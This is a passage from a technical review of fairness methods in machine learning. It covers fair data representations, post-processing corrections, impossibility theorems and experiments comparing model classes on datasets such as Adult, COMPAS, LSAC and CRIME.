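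Errors in the group labels bring back part of the gap. Suppose 10 per cent of new applicants in each group have the wrong label, for reasons unrelated to X. The average values of X̃ then differ by 0.2 between the groups. If the historical records contain the same share of errors, the designer also miscalculates the group means, and the difference rises to 0.36. Applicants in group 1 may also have a reason to give the wrong label, because they gain a full point by claiming to belong to group 0.

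The release can also expose Z to anyone who has the original inputs. In this example X − X̃ equals Z − 1/2, so a bank that asks applicants for X and buys X̃ from a bureau can work out every applicant's group by subtraction. Xu and Strohmer say their method protects against leaks because someone who obtains the transformed data can extract only the sensitive information the designer chose to leave in. This is true only if that person doesn't also have the original inputs.

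A lender that avoids group-specific cut-offs for legal reasons may have similar doubts about the transformation, because it gives two applicants with identical original records values of X̃ one point apart if they belong to different groups. Many neural encoders avoid this difficulty because they use only X after training. But Divol and Gaucher's results for predictors without Z suggest that, under this restriction, achieving parity can reduce predictive performance much more.

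### Changed populations

Xu and Strohmer assume that new applicants come from the same distribution as the training data, which they call "a ubiquitous assumption for machine learning". *Impossibility results for fair representations* shows that parity guarantees require some assumption of this kind.

The theorem covers a fixed set of possible people, divided into two groups, and a fixed representation of their data. For any yes-or-no rule that does not treat everyone alike, there is a population in which the two groups' approval rates differ by more than 90 percentage points. Because the rule is not constant, it must approve someone in one group and reject someone in the other. In a population made up of equal numbers of people like these two, the rule approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A representation can therefore guarantee parity for every population only if it makes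 everyone look the same.

The paper acknowledges that a designer who knows the population can achieve parity, but argues that designers rarely know it because applicants differ between bank branches, loan sizes and years. One of its illustrations is less persuasive. A designer's training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local branch has 80 and 37 applicants, respectively. The paper defines parity by the approval rate within each group, so changing only the groups' sizes cannot break it.

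Such a change does affect accuracy, because the barycenter weights each group by its share of the population. In the earlier example with outcomes x and x², the designer's fair prediction for two equally large groups is (x + x²)/2. If group 0 grows to 80 per cent of applicants, this prediction still satisfies parity, but its mean squared distance from m is 0.0083. The best fair prediction for the new population is 0.8x + 0.2x², which has a mean squared distance of 0.0053.

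Changes within a group can break parity, though usually by much less than in the theorem's worst case. Suppose X̃ is normal with the same mean and a variance of 1 in both groups, and a recession then lowers group 1's mean by 0.5. A cut-off at the old mean now approves 50 per cent of group 0 and 31 per cent of group 1.

If the distribution of X̃ shifts by a total variation distance of at most δ₀ in one group and δ₁ in the other, each group's approval rate under any rule based on X̃ changes by at most that group's limit, so the gap between the two rates is at most δ₀ + δ₁. In the recession example, this bound is 19.7 percentage points. It holds for every model class, but to use it the designer has to know roughly how much the population might change.

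A designer who can see the inputs and groups of recent applicants can recompute the transformation. If the new version gives every group the same distribution of X̃, the model regains parity without new outcome data or retraining, although it may have become less accurate. A post-processing correction based on last year's scores may also fail this year. But a lender that corrects its own scores sees each year's applicants, whereas a designer who released a data set and moved on may never learn that the population has changed.

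### Several tasks and other fairness criteria

For a fixed population, one data release that satisfies parity can serve any number of prediction tasks, because parity does not refer to the true outcome. *Impossibility results for fair representations* proves that reuse is much harder under equalized odds, which does refer to the true outcome.

Theorem 1 concerns two tasks for the same population, such as predicting mortgage repayment and car loan repayment. It states that if the groups have different repayment rates for at least one task, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also ensure that every classifier satisfies equalized odds for both.

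The perfect mortgage classifier is one of the classifiers a lender could use for car loans, and vice versa, so each must satisfy equalized odds when judged by the other outcome. Each group contains four types of people: those who repay both loans, only the mortgage, only the car loan, or neither. For the mortgage classifier to satisfy equalized odds on car loans, the share of people who repay the mortgage must be the same in both groups, both among those who repay the car loan and among those who don't. Judging the car-loan classifier by the mortgage outcome adds two similar conditions. Together, the four conditions force each type to make up the same proportion of both groups, so the groups' repayment rates must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

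The theorem needs an exception for tasks that are exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default on the same loan. A representation that reveals only whether a person will repay allows perfect predictions for both tasks, and every classifier based on it satisfies equalized odds.

The theorem's conditions are strict, since real data rarely allow perfect predictions and few lenders would use a mortgage classifier for car loans. Requiring every classifier to be fair makes sense mainly as protection against a user trying to discriminate. Xu and Strohmer constrain the data to achieve parity, so the theorem does not contradict their result. But it means that a designer cannot count on a similar all-purpose data release for equalized odds.

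Sufficiency, which compares success rates across groups among approved people and among rejected people, is even harder to guarantee. No representation can guarantee it for every classifier, even on a single task, unless the groups' overall success rates are already equal. This is because a lender can always approve everyone, which makes the success rate among approved people in each group equal to that group's overall rate.

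### Fair representations and accuracy

Some developers use fair representations to try to make models more accurate for every group, especially in medicine, where worsening some diagnoses to equalise the groups would be unacceptable. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that fair representations cannot improve accuracy for every group when training and test data share a distribution.

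They divide the input features into those caused by the condition being diagnosed and those caused by group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the surrounding skin tone. A fair representation is "effective" if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have encoded. It is "harmless" if it keeps everything in the inputs that helps predict the outcome in the test data.

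Their Proposition 4.8 states that a representation cannot be both if the training and test distributions are the same. They assume that an ordinary model encodes only useful information. If it encodes skin tone, skin tone must help predict the diagnosis in the training data and equally in the test data, so removing it does harm.

One step of the proof wrongly assumes that a representation independent of the group can't use group-related features. Such features can cancel each other out, as in the earlier score of −0.2 × income + 0.4 × savings. For predictions of a yes-or-no outcome, a simpler argument reaches the same conclusion. A representation of X that keeps all the information about Y must determine E(Y|X). If the representation is independent of the group, E(Y|X) is too, so a perfect ordinary model would have satisfied parity without the representation.

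This argument does not apply directly to Xu and Strohmer's method, because their transformation uses Z and can add information that X lacks. Suppose a test overstates the ability of everyone in group 1 by one point, so that X = Y + Z, and that Y is standard normal in both groups. A model that sees only X has a squared loss of about 0.2. The designer's X̃ = X − Z + 1/2 equals Y + 1/2, so a model trained on it has no loss and also satisfies parity. An ordinary model that uses both X and Z would do just as well, and no fair representation can beat m. The transformation therefore improves accuracy only for users who would otherwise have to work without Z.

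Xu and Strohmer guarantee no more than this. They assume a fixed distribution and accept lost accuracy in exchange for parity, so the proposition is mainly a warning to developers who expect a fair representation not to reduce accuracy.

The proposition also describes an ideal learner. Jones and colleagues note that an ordinary model that has too little data or fits poorly may rely on useless group information. Removing that information could help it learn from fewer records. They doubt this matters for large models trained on large data sets, but it could matter for a lender with a simple model and few records.

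The experiments cover five medical image data sets and 11 combinations of data set and sensitive attribute. When the training and test images came from the same distribution, fair representations either lowered accuracy or left it roughly unchanged in both groups.

Jones and colleagues then introduced a bias into the training images of one group and tested the models on unaltered images. They blurred half of that group's positive cases, deleted half or labelled half as negative. Fair representations clearly helped only with the blurred images, and only when a classifier could easily identify the group from the image. Under those conditions, fair representations improved accuracy for the affected group. When the groups were hard to tell apart, accuracy fell substantially for both, perhaps because the features that revealed the group were entangled with signs of disease.

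These experiments used neural encoders that take only the image as input, so they do not show how the affine method would perform. The same treatment helped with blurred images but did little or no good with missing cases or wrong labels, which suggests that developers who expect a bias in the training data to disappear after deployment should first find out how it arose.

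## What experiments across model classes show

If the fair predictor depends on the model class F, changing F on the same data should change how well a fairness method performs, and perhaps which method performs best. Xu and Strohmer provide the most direct evidence because they ran each fairness method with two model classes on every data set.

### Data sets, models and measures

| Data set | Prediction | Groups | Stated records | Model classes |
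|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 162,805 | Logistic regression, random forest |
| COMPAS | Violent reoffending | Black and white defendants | 26,390 | Logistic regression, random forest |
| LSAC | Law students' grades | White and non-white students | 20,454 | Linear regression, neural network |
| CRIME | Crimes per 100,000 residents | Communities above and below 30% Black | 1,994 | Linear regression, neural network |

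A random forest averages many decision trees. The neural network was small, with three hidden layers of 32 units.

Xu and Strohmer compared their affine data method with the older encoding methods of Zemel and Calmon on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and disparity by how far the ratio of two groups' positive prediction rates lies from 1.

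On LSAC and CRIME, Xu and Strohmer compared their method with the exact post-processing correction of Chzhen and colleagues. They measured mean squared error and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the groups' approval rates at any cut-off. They also tried an affine version of post-processing, which matches only the means and variances of the predictions.

The paper describes five-fold cross-validation with half the records for training and half for testing, except that linear regression on LSAC used 90 per cent for training because the exact correction was so slow. These splits would give the linear model about 18,400 LSAC training records and the neural network about 10,200, but the paper's table of running times lists 18,408 for both.

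The stated sizes of Adult (162,805 rows) and COMPAS (26,390 rows) are too large. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, report about 49,000 rows for Adult, and Narla lists 6,172 records for COMPAS. The stated sizes are exactly five times the 32,561 rows in Adult's standard training file and the 5,278 Black or white defendants among the 6,172 in COMPAS.

Xu and Strohmer may have counted each record once per round of cross-validation, which would not affect the results. But if their code copied the records before splitting them, the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. That would inflate the test scores of a random forest more than those of a logistic regression, because a random forest can memorise individual cases.

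### Rankings that change with the model class

On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, the methods ranked the same with logistic regression as with random forests. With both model classes, the affine data method brought disparity close to zero at a relatively high AUC, and it beat Calmon's method on both measures. Zemel's method came close to the same trade-off curve, but users could not choose a point on it.

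On LSAC and CRIME the winner changed with the model class:

| Data set | Better with linear regression | Better with neural network |
|---|---|---|
| LSAC | Affine data method | Exact post-processing |
| CRIME | Exact post-processing | Affine data method |

A developer who chose a fairness method using linear regression would therefore have chosen the wrong one for the neural network on both data sets. One would expect this if the best fairness step depends on F, but the evidence is weak because all the margins were narrow, according to Xu and Strohmer. If a coin toss had decided each of the four comparisons, the winner would have differed between the two models on both data sets one time in four.

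Xu and Strohmer traced the trade-off between accuracy and disparity by retraining the network on a series of partly transformed data sets. The resulting curve was jagged, which they attribute to randomness in training. The curve for affine post-processing, which reuses one trained network, was smooth.

Xu and Strohmer call the LSAC result consistent with their theory, presumably because an affine correction suits a linear model and a more flexible correction suits a neural network. But CRIME shows the opposite pattern. Xu and Strohmer also suggest that the exact correction can overfit because it matches every quantile of the training data. Overfitting should be worst on CRIME, which had only 997 training records, yet the exact correction performed better there with linear regression. Neither explanation accounts for all four results, so chance remains a serious possibility.

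The two methods also differ in two ways, since one changes the data with affine maps and the other changes the outputs with exact maps. Affine post-processing helps separate these differences because it changes the outputs with affine maps. It performed about as well as the affine data method on LSAC and on a version of CRIME with 87 inputs and 11 outcomes, such as house prices and rents. Applying the same kind of correction to the data instead of the outputs therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, which is encouraging for a designer who must act before anyone chooses a model.

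Whether a model needed correcting depended more on the data set than on the model class. For both model classes, dropping the sensitive attribute removed much of the disparity on Adult but little on COMPAS or CRIME. With 11 outcomes on CRIME, dropping race removed almost none of the disparity.

### Running times

Xu and Strohmer's largest reported advantage is speed. They ran these tests on a 2019 laptop, and the times are in seconds.

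| Data set | Data step, once | Exact correction, linear regression | Exact correction, neural network | Training the network once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC | 0.81 | 6,380.61 | 6,351.36 | 105.74 |
| CRIME | 3.7 | 78.21 | 78.32 | 6.57 |

Of the two methods, only exact post-processing has to run again for each model, so training and correcting both LSAC models ten times would take about 36 hours with exact post-processing and 17 minutes with the data method.

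Almost all of this gap must come from the implementation. Chzhen and colleagues' published algorithm sorts each group's predictions once, then looks up each new person's rank in the sorted list. Sorting 18,408 numbers takes roughly 260,000 comparisons and each lookup takes about 14 steps, so a laptop should finish both in well under a second.

The growth in running time also suggests that the code is the cause. LSAC has about ten times as many records as CRIME, so sorting should take about 13 times as long. The recorded time rose 82-fold, which is closer to the growth expected if the program compares every record with every other.

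Cruz and Hardt report much faster post-processing on far larger data sets, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows. Finding the cut-offs usually took only a few seconds, and computing the model's scores took most of the post-processing time. Their method imposes equalized odds on yes-or-no decisions, so it does not replace the exact correction for parity.

The data method can be slow. It took longer on CRIME than on LSAC even though CRIME has fewer records, probably because CRIME has 97 inputs instead of 9 and the method must compute square roots of larger matrices. It is also the slower choice for seeing the whole trade-off with a neural network, since training the LSAC network on 50 partly transformed data sets takes nearly an hour and a half.

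With an efficient implementation, the time spent computing corrections gives little reason to prefer the data method. These timings do not measure its other advantages.

### Correcting the most accurate model

Cruz and Hardt ran a much larger test and reached a conclusion more favourable to post-processing. They argue that earlier comparisons often put it at a disadvantage. Suppose a new method reaches 79 per cent accuracy with a disparity of 0.05, while an ordinary model post-processed to zero disparity reaches 78 per cent. The new method may look better only because it was allowed more disparity or started from a better model.

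Cruz and Hardt's remedy, which they call unprocessing, is to take a model trained for fairness and choose new group-specific cut-offs for accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the underlying scores are. They can then adjust any model's scores to match another model's level of disparity.

The experiments combined four kinds of base model with five fairness methods. The models were logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the ones before. Two of the fairness methods change the data: Zemel's encoder and a method that removes linear correlation between the inputs and Z. The other three act during training: exponentiated gradient reduction, a simpler grid search and a fair version of gradient boosting.

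Not every combination is possible, but the possible ones and the four ordinary models made 20 kinds of model. Cruz and Hardt trained each kind 50 times with randomly chosen settings, giving 1,000 models per evaluation. They ran five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey twice, first with four racial groups and then with two. With one more evaluation on a smaller health survey, this made 11 evaluations and 11,000 models.

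In each evaluation they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without regard to fairness. They used validation data to adjust its cut-offs to meet equalized odds at tolerances 0.01 apart, then compared the results with every other model on separate test data. The adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

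The selected model was a gradient boosting model on all five census tasks with four groups. On the two tasks that Cruz and Hardt show in most detail, no version of logistic regression came near the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. The model class therefore mattered a good deal, apparently because it affected the accuracy of the scores. On three of the five tasks, the selected model had gone through a fairness method before unprocessing, so these methods sometimes produced slightly better scores even though post-processing made the final adjustment.

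These results fit the theory for models close to the conditional expectation m. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting gets close to m on large tables like these, which would explain why the counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues did not appear. Cruz and Hardt are more cautious about the health survey, which has 49,075 records and gave wide confidence intervals.

Cruz and Hardt's design provides less evidence about a lender that must use a simple model. A test of the counterexamples in a restricted class would correct the best logistic regression and compare it with logistic regressions trained for fairness. Cruz and Hardt instead compared every model with the best model from any class, and repeated the analysis within gradient boosting alone. A corrected gradient-boosted model can beat every fair logistic regression even if correcting a logistic regression works badly.

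Their choice of data is also relevant to Xu and Strohmer's results. They avoided COMPAS because earlier researchers had found measurement bias and leaked outcome information in it. They also found that a benchmark with only two racial groups can be too easy. On two of the census tasks with two groups, the selected model's disparity was below 0.01 before any constraint was applied.

### Limits set by the data and losses due to the model

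Cruz and Hardt compare models with one another, so they cannot tell how far the best one is from the best possible accuracy under a fairness constraint. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) estimate that accuracy in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. They define aleatoric discrimination by the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under a fairness constraint, given the data distribution. This limit does not depend on F. Epistemic discrimination is the gap between the limit and what a particular classifier achieves.

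Fairness and accuracy depend only on how often each combination of group and outcome receives each prediction, so it isn't necessary to search over every possible classifier, which would be infeasible. For yes-or-no outcomes and two groups, these frequencies form a table of eight numbers. The hard part is determining which tables a classifier could produce from the inputs. Wang and colleagues use David Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information to rule out impossible tables step by step, which gives an upper bound on the achievable accuracy.

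Wang and colleagues tested five fairness methods, four of them post-processing methods, on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a survey of high-school students. The best methods came close to the bound under equalized odds, and stayed close when the researchers replaced a nearly optimal base classifier with an ordinary random forest.

Wang and colleagues' experiment made the task unusually easy for a flexible model, so this result is only weak evidence that restricting the model class reduces performance little. They reduced Adult to six inputs and sorted age and working hours into bands. To remove sampling error, they also trained on the entire data set and drew the test records from it. A random forest can come close to memorising the average outcome in each combination of bands, which is almost what a learner free to choose any function would do. A linear model cannot, and they did not report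 how far it falls short.

They then erased each input in the Adult dataset with a probability of 10 per cent for men and 10, 50 or 70 per cent for women, and filled each gap with the most common value. As more of the women's data disappeared, both the upper bound and the accuracy of the fairness methods fell. A better model class could not have restored the lost information, so a lender in this position would do better to collect the missing data than to keep trying new models.

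### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Both studies date from 2023, and the models available for tabular data have changed since then. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. They can make predictions for a new table from examples supplied as input, without further training.

*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same fairness step to three tabular foundation models, TabPFN, TabDPT and TabICL. The step favours examples whose group is hard to predict from their other inputs. None of the three models was consistently fairest across data sets without this step. When it was applied, all three were about equally fair, but TabPFN and TabDPT were more accurate than TabICL.

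A data constraint should produce this pattern, but the three models are closely related, so the test covers only a narrow range of model classes. The fairness step also needs its own model to estimate how predictable each person's group is, and it worked better with TabPFN than with logistic regression. A designer who intervenes on the data may avoid choosing F but still has to choose the model for the fairness step.

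*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces a model called FairTFM, which builds fairness into the advance training, and compares it with three ordinary models on 12 tasks. These are the average changes for two of its versions:

| Compared with | FairTFM-10: accuracy | FairTFM-10: parity gap | FairTFM-25: accuracy | FairTFM-25: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | −7.4% | −78.4% | −10.7% | −88.7% |
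| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | −5.9% | −79.0% | −9.2% | −89.0% |
| Logistic regression | −6.4% | −78.8% | −9.7% | −88.9% |

Every row compares the same FairTFM model with a different baseline, so the figures also show how the baselines compare. Their average accuracies were within about 2 per cent of each other, and their average parity gaps were within about 3 per cent. The paper's figures imply a larger difference in equalized odds, with a gap about 16 per cent wider for logistic regression than for XGBoost.

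Three very different model classes had almost the same average disparity before any correction. But averages can hide large differences on individual tasks, and two models with equal disparities may still need different corrections. The comparison also includes no fairness correction for the ordinary models, so it cannot show whether correcting XGBoost works better than correcting logistic regression.

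Narla (2026) applied one correction to logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting. Its effect varied with the model and the field of application. But Narla corrected random forests in only five of the eight evaluations and used default settings for every model, which may suit some model classes better than others.

Narla also found that identical runs initially gave different results, because the correction randomises some decisions near the cut-offs and the program did not control that randomness. Small differences between model classes, such as those in Xu and Strohmer's regressions, could therefore be partly noise, and measuring that noise requires repeating the correction as well as the training.

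### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments varies F while holding the data, tuning and level of fairness fixed. Xu and Strohmer may have used different amounts of training data for their two LSAC models. Wang and colleagues measured the distance from the best possible result but used only flexible base models. Narla did not tune the models or bring them to the same level of disparity.

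Cruz and Hardt came closest to testing this, using the same records and 50 random settings for every kind of model. They could fill most of the remaining gap by post-processing the best model in each class and comparing it with models from the same class that were trained to be fair, at equal disparity on the test data. Repeating this with a one-feature rule or a very small tree would show whether the post-processing failures that Woodworth and colleagues constructed also occur in real data.

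The experiments also did not test the claim that no one can settle on a correction before choosing the model. Xu and Strohmer, Cruz and Hardt, and Narla all fitted a new correction to each model, as a careful developer would. To test the claim, they would have had to fit a correction to one model class, apply it unchanged to another and measure the disparity that returned. This experiment would be easy to add, since the models already exist and correcting their outputs takes seconds.
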